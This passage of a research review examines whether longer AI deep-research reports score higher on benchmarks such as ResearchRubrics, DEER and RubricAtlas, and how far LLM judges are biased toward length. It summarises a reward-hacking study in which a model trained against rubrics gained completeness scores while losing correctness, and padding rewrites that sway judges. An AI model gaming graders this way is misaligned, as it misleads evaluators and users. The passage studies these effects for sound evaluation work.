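The scoring rules help explain why length is more closely related to depth than to breadth. A report needs few words for breadth if the system picks the right topics, but depth requires many specific facts and therefore more text. For example, a report that covered only the ten first-step facts, perhaps in ten sentences, would get 60% for breadth, 25% for depth and about 39% overall, which is more than Qwen Deep Research's average. A system can't aim for this result because it doesn't know which ten facts the benchmark expects.

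DRBench Pro also has no penalties, so false or irrelevant text doesn't lower the score. DRACO also rewards accuracy and presentation and subtracts points for faults, so the link between length and score should be weaker there. Its correlation is 0.32 for breadth and depth but zero overall, which fits this explanation. The benchmarks also differ in their systems and units of length, so we can't attribute the gap between DRBench Pro's 0.54 and DRACO's zero to scoring alone.

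### Does writing more improve coverage?

The correlation in DRBench Pro comes largely from the seven local configurations. Ranking them by length gives the same order as ranking them by coverage, except that MiniMax M3 and GLM 5.2 tie on coverage. Among the other nine configurations, the correlation is only 0.28. The local models used the same tools and sources but differed in ability, and a more capable model may both write more and find better material.

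The developers reran the seven models on 24 questions with a target of 1,200 words. Without the target, Qwen3.8 Max averaged 2,252 words on these questions and Gemma 4 31B averaged 643, and Qwen led by 17.0 points of coverage. With the target, they averaged 1,198 and 1,035 words, and Qwen's lead fell by nearly half, to 9.3 points. The benchmark checks for specific facts, so the 5.8 points Qwen lost were probably mostly for facts it left out to meet the target.

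More room to write didn't improve every model's coverage. Qwen3.7 Plus went from 878 to 1,163 words, and its coverage fell from 35.8% to 33.4%. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote slightly less, and its coverage rose 1.2 points. Changes this small on 24 questions could be chance, but they give no sign that 300 more words from Qwen3.7 Plus would improve its coverage much.

The short reports did leave out material that the models had already found. The developers scored each model's retrieved material the same way as its final report, again on 24 questions. Across the seven models, 47% of the facts fully covered in the retrieved material were no longer fully covered in the reports. Qwen3.7 Plus had retrieved about as much as Qwen3.8 Max, with slightly higher breadth and slightly lower depth. Yet its reports kept only 36.4% of the facts it had found, compared with 65.6% for Qwen3.8 Max. A higher word target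 didn't raise its coverage, so it probably lost facts through poor choices about what to include as well as a lack of space.

Changing the research process can have a large effect even when the model stays the same. The developers also ran DeepSeek V4 Flash in LangChain Open Deep Research, an open-source research program. Its reports grew from 1,437 to 7,130 words, and coverage rose from 45.4% to 57.1%. Depth rose by 16.8 points and breadth by 6.5. But the program also made 134 successful searches per question instead of 10, and it searched the web instead of a fixed copy of Wikipedia. Much of the gain probably came from facts included in the added text, but the program had to find those facts before it could report them.

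Qwen3.8 Max shows the opposite pattern. With its provider's web search, it wrote 34% more words than in the local program but scored 11.4 points lower on coverage. The difference was largest in breadth, so the longer reports missed more of the main directions.

A longer report can also score lower than a shorter one on the same question with the same tools. One question asked for a cultural history of Horn & Hardart, an American restaurant chain that sold food from vending machines. GLM 5.2 retrieved 112 pages and wrote 2,214 words, while DeepSeek V4 Flash retrieved 43 pages and wrote 1,372. Part of GLM's effort went into revisiting the same sources and expanding on background. Its report covered 29.2% of the expected knowledge, compared with 45.5% for DeepSeek's.

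## ResearchRubrics and DEER: length and score report by report

Comparing system averages gives few data points, only seven in DRACO and 16 in DRBench Pro. ResearchRubrics (Sharma and colleagues) and *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead relate length to score across individual reports. In ResearchRubrics, a system's longer reports tend to score slightly higher than its shorter ones, while in DEER, length and quality are almost unrelated. Both results can be right, because the two benchmarks reward different things and compare different sets of reports.

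### The ResearchRubrics test

Sharma and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI, released ResearchRubrics in November 2025 and later published it at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. Its 101 prompts resemble ordinary users' requests and cover subjects such as history, business planning and consumer purchases. Each prompt has 20 to 43 grading criteria. One expert drafted the prompt and criteria, a second reviewed them and returned them for revision until satisfied, and a third made the final changes. "Expert" here means someone with a strong technical background and skill in designing tasks, not a specialist in the prompt's subject.

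One prompt is about whether social media has done society more good or more harm. A report earns 5 points for covering at least five areas of society, such as mental health and the economy. It earns 3 for discussing a law or policy made in response to the effects of social media, and loses 4 for making sweeping statements about mental health without citations.

About 28% of the criteria check explicit requests in the prompt. Another 39% are implicit and are for points that a well-informed person would expect without asking, such as side effects in an explanation of a medical treatment. The experts' implicit criteria aren't in the prompt, so a report that covers more ground is more likely to meet them. In an average task, implicit criteria made up 45% to 49% of the criteria that reports failed.

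Sharma and colleagues tested the deep research products of Google, OpenAI and Perplexity. The table gives each product's score with partial credit and the correlation between word count and score across its reports.

| System | Mean words | Standard deviation of words | Score (%) | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 7,519 | 2,448 | 67.7 | 0.280 | 0.005 |
| ChatGPT | 6,270 | 3,684 | 66.4 | 0.266 | 0.007 |
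| Perplexity | 1,829 | 1,128 | 56.6 | 0.153 | 0.126 |

The systems that wrote more also scored higher on average, but with only three systems, the rankings by length and score would match by chance one time in six. The score ranking also doesn't hold on other benchmarks, since Perplexity came last here but first in DRACO.

The correlations are more informative than the averages. Each one covers 101 reports by a single system, so differences between the companies' models or house styles can't explain it. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least as far from zero as the one observed if length and score were unrelated.

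Sharma and colleagues also ran the analysis with tokens instead of words and with a stricter score that gives no partial credit. Across the four combinations of length measure and score, the correlation ranged from 0.20 to 0.28 for Gemini, from 0.24 to 0.27 for ChatGPT and from 0.10 to 0.17 for Perplexity. All the Gemini and ChatGPT correlations were statistically significant at the 5% level, but none of the Perplexity ones were. Words and tokens gave similar results, so links probably don't explain the pattern.

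### What a correlation of 0.25 means

With a correlation of 0.25 between length and score, a straight-line relationship between the two accounts for about 6% of the variance in scores (0.25 squared), and even that 6% is not necessarily an effect of length. The other 94% goes with other things, such as the difficulty of the task and the quality of the sources.

A correlation of 0.25 means that, of two reports picked at random from the same system, the longer one has the higher score about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if length and score were unrelated. This assumes that length and score follow a bell-shaped joint distribution.

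The number of points that go with each additional word depends on how much lengths and scores vary, as well as on the correlation. If each system's scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the expected difference in score for 1,000 additional words is the correlation times 15, divided by the standard deviation of length in thousands of words. This gives 0.266 × 15 / 3.684, or about 1.1 points, for ChatGPT, 1.7 for Gemini, and 2.0 for Perplexity.

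Perplexity's reports vary much less in length than ChatGPT's, which tends to weaken the correlation between length and score. Perplexity could therefore have the weakest correlation and still have the largest difference in score per 1,000 words. Sharma and colleagues note that the system with the shortest reports has the lowest correlations, but this doesn't mean that additional text matters less for that system.

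The difference between the correlations is also uncertain. With 101 reports, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.09 to 0.45 for Gemini and from −0.04 to 0.34 for Perplexity. The intervals overlap so much that the true correlations could be equal, or Perplexity's could be higher.

### Fuller reports or swayed judges

Sharma and colleagues consider two explanations for the positive correlations, that longer reports have fuller content and that the judges are biased towards length. In their appendix they lean towards the first, attributing the correlation mainly to "legitimate information density rather than padding". The correlations fit both explanations and can't show which is right, which is why Sharma and colleagues also call for a controlled experiment.

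Checking one criterion at a time should make length bias less likely. The judge receives the whole report and a single criterion, and is told to rely only on what the report contains. It must return a verdict, its reasoning, quotations as evidence, and a list of missing elements. A long report that feels thorough shouldn't pass a criterion about social media laws if it mentions none.

But many criteria leave room for judgment. A 7,500-word report on social media may well mention a law in passing, and the judge has to decide whether that is enough. A generous judge would give long reports many points or half-points for such mentions. The judge could also overlook a relevant paragraph in the middle of a long text and give the report too low a score.

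Judges agree with human graders much less when they can award half-points. Agreement, measured by an F1 score that runs from 0 to 1 and gives each type of verdict equal weight, was 0.72 to 0.76 without partial credit and 0.53 to 0.57 with it. Gemini's correlation between words and score was also higher with partial credit, at 0.28 compared with 0.20. This increase could come from judges being generous with half-points for long reports, or from reports that really do cover many points incompletely. ChatGPT's correlation hardly changed, so the increase is weak evidence for either explanation.

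Two further analyses of the same reports would narrow the possible explanations without a new experiment. The first could calculate the correlation separately for each type of criterion. If longer reports score higher because they contain more, the correlation should be strongest for implicit criteria and weak for criteria about tone or format, which more text doesn't help to meet. If the judge is biased towards length in general, longer reports should score higher on all of them. The second analysis could use the verdicts of the nine human graders, who assessed all 303 reports. If the correlation disappeared, the LLM judges would be the likely cause. If it remained, fuller content would be a more likely explanation, though people can also favour long text.

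Differences between tasks may also distort the correlations. Gemini averaged 71.9% on tasks that need a single step of reasoning and 66.1% on tasks that need four or more dependent steps. ChatGPT's average fell from 69.1% to 64.9%. If the systems write more on the harder tasks, the correlation of 0.25 understates the advantage of longer reports on equally hard tasks. Richer sources on some topics could have the opposite effect, by making reports both longer and better.

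Testing the effect of length while holding content constant is difficult, because a system asked for a shorter report has to choose what to leave out. *DRBench Pro* gives this as a reason not to impose equal lengths in its main evaluation. The padding experiment in *RubricAtlas* (2026) avoids the problem by adding irrelevant or repeated text to finished reports.

### How DEER measures quality

Han and colleagues, most of them at LG AI Research, built DEER from 50 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions written by subject experts. Other experts turned each question into a request for a report and removed anything that gave away the answer. One request is for a technical report on value iteration, a method for finding the best sequence of decisions under uncertainty. The report must explain when the method converges on the best solution at a geometric rate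 and when it fails to.

An LLM judge, GPT-5.2, gives every report a score from 1 to 10 on each of the same 101 rubric items. Of these, 66 measure coverage, meaning whether the required components are present, and 35 measure how well the report handles them. The judge also receives expert guidance on what a good report on that task must contain. For value iteration, the guidance lists 12 elements, including a proof of convergence and an example where convergence fails.

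The item scores feed into five dimensions of report quality: fulfilment of the request, soundness of the analysis, structure, format and style, and ethics. DEER has two more dimensions for the use of outside information. A separate program scores these two by extracting claims and checking them against their sources. The length analysis uses only the five quality dimensions.

Han and colleagues tested 16 systems on all 50 tasks, which produced 800 reports. Only five of the 16 are deep research systems. Eight are language models that answered without searching the web, and three are models with web search.

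### A correlation near zero

Across all 800 reports, the Pearson correlation between word count and the mean of the five quality scores is −0.02 (p = 0.67). Spearman's rank correlation is 0.10 (p < 0.01). The rank correlation is statistically significant because there are so many reports, but length rank accounts for only about 1% of the variance in score rank. A few very long reports with low scores could explain why the two correlations differ, since extreme lengths affect Pearson's much more than Spearman's.

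An overall correlation could be near zero even if longer reports did better on half the tasks and worse on the other half. Han and colleagues therefore calculated a separate correlation for each task, using its 16 reports.

| Correlation within a task | Tasks (Pearson) | Tasks (Spearman) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.6 to −0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.4 to −0.2 | 3 | 7 |
| −0.2 to 0.2 | 36 | 32 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 6 | 7 |
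| 0.4 to 0.6 | 4 | 3 |

Most tasks fall in the middle row, with the rest on both sides of it. Placing every task at the midpoint of its range gives an average correlation of about 0.05 for Pearson and 0.02 for Spearman. Han and colleagues conclude that strong positive and negative correlations are not cancelling each other out, and that report length does not substantially affect their quality scores.

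A single task is weak evidence, because a correlation based on 16 reports has to reach about 0.50 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. The ten tasks with Pearson correlations above 0.2 are therefore no evidence that length helps on those topics. The 50 tasks together are more informative. If the true correlation were 0.25 on every task, about 29 should show a correlation of 0.2 or more, but only ten do. Small-sample noise alone therefore can't explain the difference from ResearchRubrics.

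The correlations vary less than chance would predict. If length and score were unrelated and the tasks were independent, about 27 of the 50 Pearson correlations should lie between −0.2 and 0.2, but 36 do. This is probably because the same 16 systems appear in every task. If some systems always write long reports and some always score well, every task produces roughly the same correlation. The 50 tasks then partly repeat one comparison of 16 systems, so the 800 reports are weaker evidence than 800 independent ones would be.

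### What each benchmark rewards

The results differ partly because ResearchRubrics gives more credit for content. Two thirds of its criteria check explicit or implicit requirements, and each additional point a report covers can raise the score. In DEER, completeness is one of three parts of request fulfilment, which is one of five quality dimensions, so it makes up about a fifteenth of the quality score. Some of the other items also depend on content, but many concern a clear introduction, consistent terminology, conclusions that follow from the evidence and similar qualities. Another 3,000 words of findings wouldn't improve those scores and could make the report harder to organise.

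DEER's length analysis leaves out two dimensions, which are more closely tied to quantity than the rest. One of them, information sufficiency, partly scores the number of acceptable claims. This score starts at 1 and rises by a point for every 15 claims, until it reaches 10 at 136 claims. Acceptable claims include statements that merely restate the report's own content, so even a longer summary can raise the count, though it would also lower the share of claims that rest on outside evidence, which is another part of the same dimension. DEER scores the numbers of valid citations and references in a similar way. Its overall score averages all seven dimensions, so it may well have a higher correlation with length than the quality scores do.

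The averages for the four types of system show how different these measures are. They come from the published scores of the individual systems.

| Type of system | Systems | Report quality | Information sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 4 | 6.21 | 3.96 |
| Model with reasoning | 4 | 6.68 | 4.17 |
| Model with reasoning and web search | 3 | 6.22 | 6.41 |
| Deep research system | 5 | 5.99 | 6.89 |

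Deep research systems have the highest average score for information sufficiency and the lowest for report quality. Han and colleagues suggest that material from many outside sources can make the definition of the problem and the structure of the argument less clear.

Accuracy also need not rise with length. *ASTRA* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that investigates support tickets and writes diagnostic reports. Its developers divided 987 reports into five groups by character count. Mean accuracy was 2.75 for the shortest group and 2.59 for the longest. Like the correlations in ResearchRubrics, this comparison covers a single system, but it shows a slight decline instead of a rise. Support tickets differ from open research questions, but the result fits the idea that longer reports score higher mainly when the scoring rewards coverage.

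The judges also differ between ResearchRubrics, which used GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and DEER, whose quality scores come from GPT-5.2 with expert guidance. On 45 reports that human experts had also graded, the guidance raised the average correlation between LLM and human scores from 0.64 to 0.73. A judge with such guidance may be less influenced by length. But the criteria in ResearchRubrics are also specific, and many list examples of correct answers, so it is unclear which judges should be more prone to length bias.

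### Within systems and across them

ResearchRubrics also compares reports by the same system on different tasks, while DEER's task-level analysis compares reports by different systems on the same task. If the systems that write the most have lower quality scores for other reasons, DEER's analysis might not show a real tendency for each system's longer reports to score higher.

A standard formula shows how this can happen. Let *a* be the share of the variance in length that lies between systems, and *b* the same share for scores. Let *w* be the correlation within systems, and *s* the correlation between the systems' average lengths and average scores. With equal numbers of reports from each system, the correlation across all reports is

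*w* × √((1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)) + *s* × √(*ab*).

Suppose *w* is 0.25, as in ResearchRubrics, and half the variance in length and a fifth of the variance in scores lie between systems. The first term is then 0.25 × √0.40, or about 0.16. If *s* is −0.5, the second term is −0.5 × √0.10, or about −0.16, and the overall correlation is zero.

These shares are assumptions, but a negative *s* is plausible in DEER because the deep research systems have the lowest average quality and probably wrote some of the longest reports. All three systems in ResearchRubrics have web search, and they show the opposite pattern, in which the highest-scoring system wrote the longest reports.

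The level of comparison matters even more for exam answers. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six configurations of two language models answer 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations, then grade the answers against official rubrics. Among answers to the same question, length and score correlated at about 0.6 to 0.7. But Lin found no scoring advantage for length when comparing the models that wrote the answers. Lin describes this as a case of Simpson's paradox and concludes that the graders did not favour long answers.

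DEER's reports could show directly whether the level of comparison explains the difference from ResearchRubrics. Each of the 16 systems wrote 50 reports, so one could calculate the correlation between length and quality within each system, as Sharma and colleagues did. If most of these correlations were near 0.25, the two benchmarks would show a similar relationship within systems. If they were near zero, the difference would have to come from the tasks, the judges or the scoring criteria.

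## RubricAtlas: what happens when text is added or deleted

ResearchRubrics and DEER correlate length with score across reports that differ in content as well as length. *RubricAtlas*, a benchmark from October 2026, does the same, but it also altered 30 finished reports and scored them again. The score for a question fell sharply when the passages answering it were deleted. Adding irrelevant or repeated text had no detectable effect, though the experiment was too small to rule out a modest one.

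### How RubricAtlas scores completeness

The developers, who work at the Chinese AI company StepFun, started with 3,079 Chinese financial research reports that 64 institutions issued between January and September 2026. They sorted the reports into 99 types, such as studies of oil and gas producers, and used language models to find the questions that recur within each type. An expert report typically addressed only about 54% of the questions for its type. Longer reports addressed more of them, with 63% for the longest third and 50% for the shortest.

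The resulting rubrics contain 921 questions and 8,160 yes-or-no requirements, called checkpoints. One question about oil and gas producers is which verifiable capabilities give a company an advantage over its peers, and whether that advantage can last. A complete answer names capabilities and supports them with figures, compares the company with named peers, and explains what could sustain or erode the advantage.

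An LLM judge selects the passages of a report that bear on each question, then checks them against the requirements. The score for each part of the answer is the share of its checkpoints that the report passes. It drops to zero if the report offers a substitute that the developers ruled out, such as an industry average in place of named peers. The score for the question is the average of its parts' scores.

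Suppose each of the three parts has three checkpoints. A report passes all of them for the first part, uses an industry average for the second, and passes one checkpoint for the third. Its score for the question is (1 + 0 + 1/3) / 3, or about 0.44. The report's completeness score, from 0 to 100, is a weighted average over all its questions. Common questions, which more than half of the expert reports address, have a weight of 10, and less common ones 20.

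The completeness score doesn't measure whether a report is correct. A report can pass the checkpoints for a peer comparison with wrong figures or badly chosen peers, and the judges can't search the web to check. The developers tested for ten kinds of flawed argument but left the results out of the score because their two judges seldom flagged the same flaws. Adding text is also unlikely to lower the score, because the only penalties are for the ruled-out substitutes, and the judges applied them in at most about 1% of cases.

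A gain in completeness can therefore hide a loss of quality. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small language model to score well on medical rubrics. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics they analysed went to criteria that reward an answer for including something. Three leading models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without them. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. The trained model's answers were also longer and contained more incorrect claims.

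### The association between length and completeness

Ten language models wrote the reports for RubricAtlas, using the same web search and page-reading tools. The main comparison covers the 98 tasks that all ten completed, or 980 reports. Two judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GPT-6-luna, scored every report separately. They agreed on 85.4% of checkpoints, and GPT-6-luna's scores averaged 8.0 points lower.

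Longer reports scored higher under both judges. Under the DeepSeek judge, the developers found that scores rose by 9.2 points per unit of the natural logarithm of length, so doubling the length went with about 6.4 more points (9.2 × ln 2).

| | DeepSeek judge | GPT judge |
|---|---|---|
| Points per natural-log unit of length | 9.2 | 5.7 |
| Standard error | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Points for twice the length | 6.4 | 4.0 |
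| Points for 40% more length | 3.1 | 1.9 |

Because the scale is logarithmic, each additional 1,000 words is associated with a smaller gain than the last. Under the DeepSeek judge, going from 2,000 to 3,000 words corresponds to a gain of 3.7 points, while going from 8,000 to 9,000 corresponds to a gain of 1.1.

The regression gives every agent and every task its own baseline, so it tests whether a report that is long for its agent and task also scores higher than expected. A generally strong, wordy system or a generally easy, broad task could have produced the earlier correlations, but neither can produce an association here. An agent that happens to find more on a particular task may still write a longer and more complete report.

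The number of pages an agent read explains little of the association. Agents that read more pages tended to write longer reports, with a correlation of 0.44 within tasks. But when the developers added page reads to the regression, the DeepSeek judge's slope fell only from 9.2 to 8.6. Page reads are a crude measure of research, though, because one good source can supply more useful information than ten poor ones.

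Coverage is a more promising explanation. It is the one Lin gives for the similar pattern in exam answers, where the answers that met more of the rubric's criteria were both longer and better.

Coverage can't explain why the two RubricAtlas judges have different slopes, because they scored the same reports. The gap between an agent's two scores also grows with the average length of its reports, with a correlation of 0.82 across the ten agents. Either the DeepSeek judge gives long reports too much credit, or the GPT judge misses some of their content. A judge can miss relevant passages when it selects the evidence for a question, and this is probably more likely in a long report.

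A small human check slightly favours the second explanation. The first author, a graduate student in finance, assessed 300 checkpoints without seeing the judges' verdicts. In 50 of them, the DeepSeek judge had passed the report and the GPT judge had failed it, and the author agreed with DeepSeek in 34. But this was one person's opinion, and the developers didn't choose the cases by report length.

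### Adding 40% more text

The padding experiment used reports by three agents on ten tasks. In one version, the developers added 40% more text from an unrelated kind of research. In another, they duplicated paragraphs from the report itself. Both judges then repeated the whole evaluation on each altered report, including the selection of passages.

The DeepSeek judge's scores fell by 2.5 points on average when it re-evaluated the unchanged reports, possibly because the developers had condensed some of the instructions. Compared with the original scores, adding irrelevant text appeared to lower scores by 1.4 points and duplicating text by 2.1. The developers therefore used the re-evaluated scores as the baseline instead, which turned both apparent losses into small gains.

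| Judge | Added text | Net change (points) | 95% interval | Change predicted from the slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Irrelevant | +1.1 | −0.9 to 3.2 | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek | Duplicated | +0.5 | −1.3 to 2.5 | 3.1 |
| GPT | Irrelevant | +0.8 | −1.4 to 3.0 | 1.9 |
| GPT | Duplicated | 0.0 | −2.1 to 2.1 | 1.9 |

All four intervals include zero, so the experiment gives no evidence that padding helps, but it doesn't show that padding is useless either. The last column gives the expected gain if length alone caused the whole association. For the DeepSeek judge, this is 9.2 × ln 1.4, or 3.1 points. Three of the four intervals also include the expected gain.

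The exception is duplicated text under the DeepSeek judge, where the interval ends at 2.5. Even this result is not decisive, because the slope is an estimate with a 95% interval of about 5.9 to 12.5. A slope of 5.9 would predict a gain of only 2.0 points.

All four estimates are closer to zero than to the predicted gain, which is some evidence that length isn't the whole explanation. But they come from the same 30 reports, so they aren't four independent tests. The intervals extend about 2 points on either side of the estimates. Halving that margin would take roughly four times as many reports, or about 120, and would make it much easier to tell a gain of 1.9 points from no gain.

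### Deleting the answer to one question

In the deletion test, the developers removed every passage that answered a chosen question. The average score for these questions fell from 0.64 to 0.21 with the DeepSeek judge and from 0.57 to 0.19 with the GPT judge. The results cover 27 questions because three of the original 30 were not in the final rubrics. Scores fell on 20 of the 27 with the DeepSeek judge and on 22 with the GPT judge. Some of the questions whose scores didn't fall may already have had low scores, or other passages may have partly answered them.

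Scores on questions that didn't rely on any deleted passage changed by about 0.03 on average, roughly as much as when the judges re-evaluated unchanged reports. If the judges had marked the report down for being shorter, these scores should have fallen too. Scores on questions that relied on some of the deleted passages fell by 0.19 on average under both judges, compared with 0.11 and 0.08 on re-evaluation.

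The effect on a whole report is easier to compare with the length slope. An average type has about five common questions and four less common ones, for a total weight of 5 × 10 + 4 × 20 = 130. If the score for one common question falls by 0.43, the average under the DeepSeek judge, the report loses 0.43 × 10/130 × 100, or 3.3 points. The same fall on a less common question would lower the report's score by 6.6 points. By the DeepSeek judge's slope, reports would be about 30% and 51% shorter for differences of this size. The passages for one question out of nine probably make up a much smaller share of the text, so the content removed matters more than the number of words.

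### Filler that stays on topic

The scoring method makes it fairly easy for a judge to ignore irrelevant and duplicated text. A judge is unlikely to select a passage about another subject, and a second copy of a paragraph can't satisfy a checkpoint that the first copy failed. Padding in actual research reports is more likely to be general background, restatements of the question and broad remarks that would fit almost any company.

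A judge could well select empty passages because they are on topic. Suppose a checkpoint requires the report to explain what could erode a gas producer's advantage. The sentence "market conditions may change" is useless to the reader, but a lenient judge might accept it. A longer report has room for more sentences like this. The developers say they didn't test the effect of adding text that is on topic but empty.

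Similar experiments on shorter texts have had mixed results. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, padded 545 students' answers about how to handle difficult situations. A system based on language models scored the answers from 1 to 5. Adding a sentence that rephrased the situation made the answers 77% longer but barely changed the average score, from 3.11 to 3.12. Repeating the whole answer lowered the average to 2.82. Adding a stock sentence that promised a respectful and non-judgmental approach raised it to 3.28 with only 12 more words. That sentence required no thought about the particular situation, but it resembled what the system was designed to reward.

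Cachola, Kriz and colleagues (2026), in *Information Satisfaction*, had a language model lengthen summaries of scientific papers without adding information. Two LLM judges rated the longer versions more than 5% higher for informativeness and overall quality. But both judges also rated shortened versions higher for informativeness, so the rewriting itself may explain part of the increase. The larger judge's ratings for relevance and consistency stayed within 5% of its ratings for the originals. Judges may therefore be harder to influence on narrow criteria than on broad impressions. That would be an advantage of RubricAtlas's checkpoints, but its padding experiment doesn't test this.

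Asking a model to write more doesn't isolate the effect of empty text either. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), two models wrote concise, default and detailed answers to medical questions. Scores rose by 0.058, or 5.8% of the available points, per 1,000 additional characters. The developers note that this figure combines the effects of length and content, since a model asked for more detail also includes different things.

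A direct test would add on-topic sentences to each paragraph of a finished report without satisfying any more checkpoints. A person would have to confirm that the additions satisfy no new checkpoints before the judges scored the report, because a language model asked to add nothing new may still add new content.

The RubricAtlas results also come entirely from Chinese-language tasks and reports about finance, a field where expert reports of the same type address many of the same questions. An essay in history or philosophy may have no comparable list of expected analyses, so the slope and the effect of padding could both be different there.

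### Comparing agents at similar lengths

Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the longest reports on average and came first under both judges. It led second-placed GLM-5.3 by 2.0 points under the DeepSeek judge and 1.0 under the GPT judge, and either lead could be due to chance. At the DeepSeek judge's slope, a 2.0-point lead corresponds to a report about 24% longer. The developers therefore checked in two ways whether the ranking depends on length.

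The first was a regression that estimates the agents' scores at equal length. Claude stayed first under both judges. GLM stayed second under the GPT judge, but Mimo-V2.6-Pro took second place under the DeepSeek judge. The published rank correlations are 0.73 under the DeepSeek judge and 0.87 under the GPT judge, which means the adjustment reversed six and three, respectively, of the 45 pairs that ten agents form. The two judges' unadjusted rankings also disagree on three pairs, so correcting for length changes the ranking about as much as changing the judge, or somewhat more.

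The second method compared only reports on the same task whose lengths differed by no more than 20%. Under this rule, Claude won 52% of its comparisons, Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro 54% and GLM 60%. Doubao had been seventh in the DeepSeek judge's main ranking.

The order of these three is uncertain. Ten reports on each of 98 tasks form 4,410 pairs, but only 1,607 of them were close enough in length to compare. Each agent therefore had about 321 comparisons on average, which gives its win rate a margin of error of at least 5 percentage points. Claude probably had fewer comparisons, since its reports were usually longer than the others.

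Matching also changes which opponents an agent meets. Kimi-K3 wrote the shortest reports and finished in the bottom three, so Claude probably had few chances to beat it at a similar length. A win rate counts a narrow win the same as a large one, while the regression uses the size of every difference. The regression keeps all the reports, but it assumes that length has the same relationship with score for every agent. The developers therefore don't treat either result as the corrected ranking.

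The scores by question type suggest that Claude's additional text may address the less common questions. With DeepSeek as the judge, Claude, GLM and Doubao scored within half a point of one another on the common questions, but on the less common ones Claude scored 54.2, GLM 51.1 and Doubao 47.8. If Claude's reports were longer because they covered more of these questions, comparing agents at equal length would remove part of what made its reports more complete.

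## Whether human and machine judges favour longer reports

RubricAtlas found that padding did not clearly raise scores, but its judges checked one narrow requirement at a time. A judge that picks the better of two whole reports can more easily base its choice on length. In experiments, language models have favoured longer text in some settings and marked it down in others.

### Measuring length bias

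A judge that usually picks the longer report isn't necessarily biased, because the longer report may usually be better. Bias is easier to detect when the shorter report is better. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares a judge's accuracy on pairs where people preferred the longer answer with its accuracy on pairs where they preferred the shorter one. Length bias is the first accuracy minus the second, so a positive value means the judge leans towards longer text and a negative value means it leans towards shorter text.

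Suppose people compared 200 pairs of reports and preferred the longer one in 120 pairs and the shorter one in 80. The table shows how three invented judges would score.

| Judge | Accuracy when the longer is better | Accuracy when the shorter is better | Overall accuracy | Length bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 96 of 120 (80%) | 44 of 80 (55%) | 70% | +25 points |
| Always picks the longer | 120 of 120 (100%) | 0 of 80 (0%) | 60% | +100 points |
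| Tosses a coin | 60 of 120 (50%) | 40 of 80 (50%) | 50% | 0 points |

Judge A picks the longer report in 132 pairs, or 66%, which is close to the human figure of 60%. The gap is small despite Judge A's length bias of 25 points because the 24 pairs in which it wrongly picks the shorter report partly offset the 36 in which it wrongly picks the longer one. If humans had preferred the longer report in exactly half the pairs, a judge with this bias would have picked the longer report 62.5% of the time. With only 200 pairs, the 95% margin of error on the bias is about 13 points either way.

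A judge's overall accuracy can hide a bias towards longer reports. The judge that always picks the longer report is right 60% of the time without considering what either report says, and it would be right 75% of the time on a test where the longer report was better in 75% of the pairs.

A judge with a length bias of zero isn't necessarily good, since flipping a coin would also give zero. A positive value doesn't prove that length caused the errors, because the pairs where the shorter report is better may be harder to judge. In those pairs, the shorter report is often better because the longer one contains a mistake, and a mistake is harder to notice than a missing topic.

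Zou and colleagues found a version of this problem in models that judge answers about images. They repeated the calculation with the more informative answer in place of the longer one, and the bias towards informative answers was larger than length bias for every model. For GPT-4o on one benchmark, it was 59.0 points, and it fell to 44.6 points when they equalised the lengths of the answers. The judges mostly favoured detail, whether or not it was true, and length explained only part of the bias. The answers were much shorter than research reports, but a judge could favour a report full of wrong figures in the same way.

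### Adding words without adding information

Comparing a report with a longer version of itself avoids the problem of unequal difficulty. Zhao, Huan and colleagues (2026) did this in *ReportLogic*, a study of logical quality, meaning whether a reader can follow a report's argument and check its conclusions. They sampled 300 research questions, each with a report. For the length test, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite the reports by adding paraphrases but no new information. Two trained annotators then checked that the logical content hadn't changed.

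Other rewrites changed the presentation by adding headings and signposts, labelling existing statements as "evidence", spelling out existing causal links step by step, or adding cautious qualifications. The LLM judges then compared each rewrite with the original, using questions written for that pair of reports. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the judge preferred the rewrite.

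Across the judges, added length was the most consistently misleading of these changes. Headings and "evidence" labels also misled them to some extent, and cautious wording had the least effect. Zhao and colleagues rank the changes in their discussion without quoting success rates.

A success rate is hard to interpret without a baseline. A judge that sees no difference between the two versions but must choose one would pick the longer version half the time, so a rate of 50% could reflect guessing. If the judge can declare a tie, even a rate of 30% could reflect a bias, provided the judge picked the original much less often. A comparison with cautious wording is more informative than the rate alone, because the judges faced the same kind of choice and the cautious rewrites succeeded less often.

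Zhao and colleagues also trained their own judge, LogicJudge, and tried to make it resistant to length. It compares two reports on eight aspects of logic before giving an overall verdict. Its training examples came from o3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and were kept only if all three models agreed and gave the same verdict when the order of the reports changed. LogicJudge matched human verdicts on 73% to 75% of pairs, more than any of the other judges. It resisted most of the manipulations well, but length was one of its two remaining weaknesses.

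They suggest that restating a point can make it easier to trace a claim to its support, which the judge is looking for, and that this small improvement may tip the verdict when two reports are otherwise equal. Another possibility is that the three teacher models share a preference for length. Requiring them to agree removes errors that only one makes, but keeps any bias they have in common.

These results are compatible with the RubricAtlas experiment, where the padding was either off topic or an exact copy. A fluent paraphrase stays on topic and is harder to dismiss, and a judge comparing two versions of the same argument has little besides length to tell them apart.

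### How reliable judges are on long text

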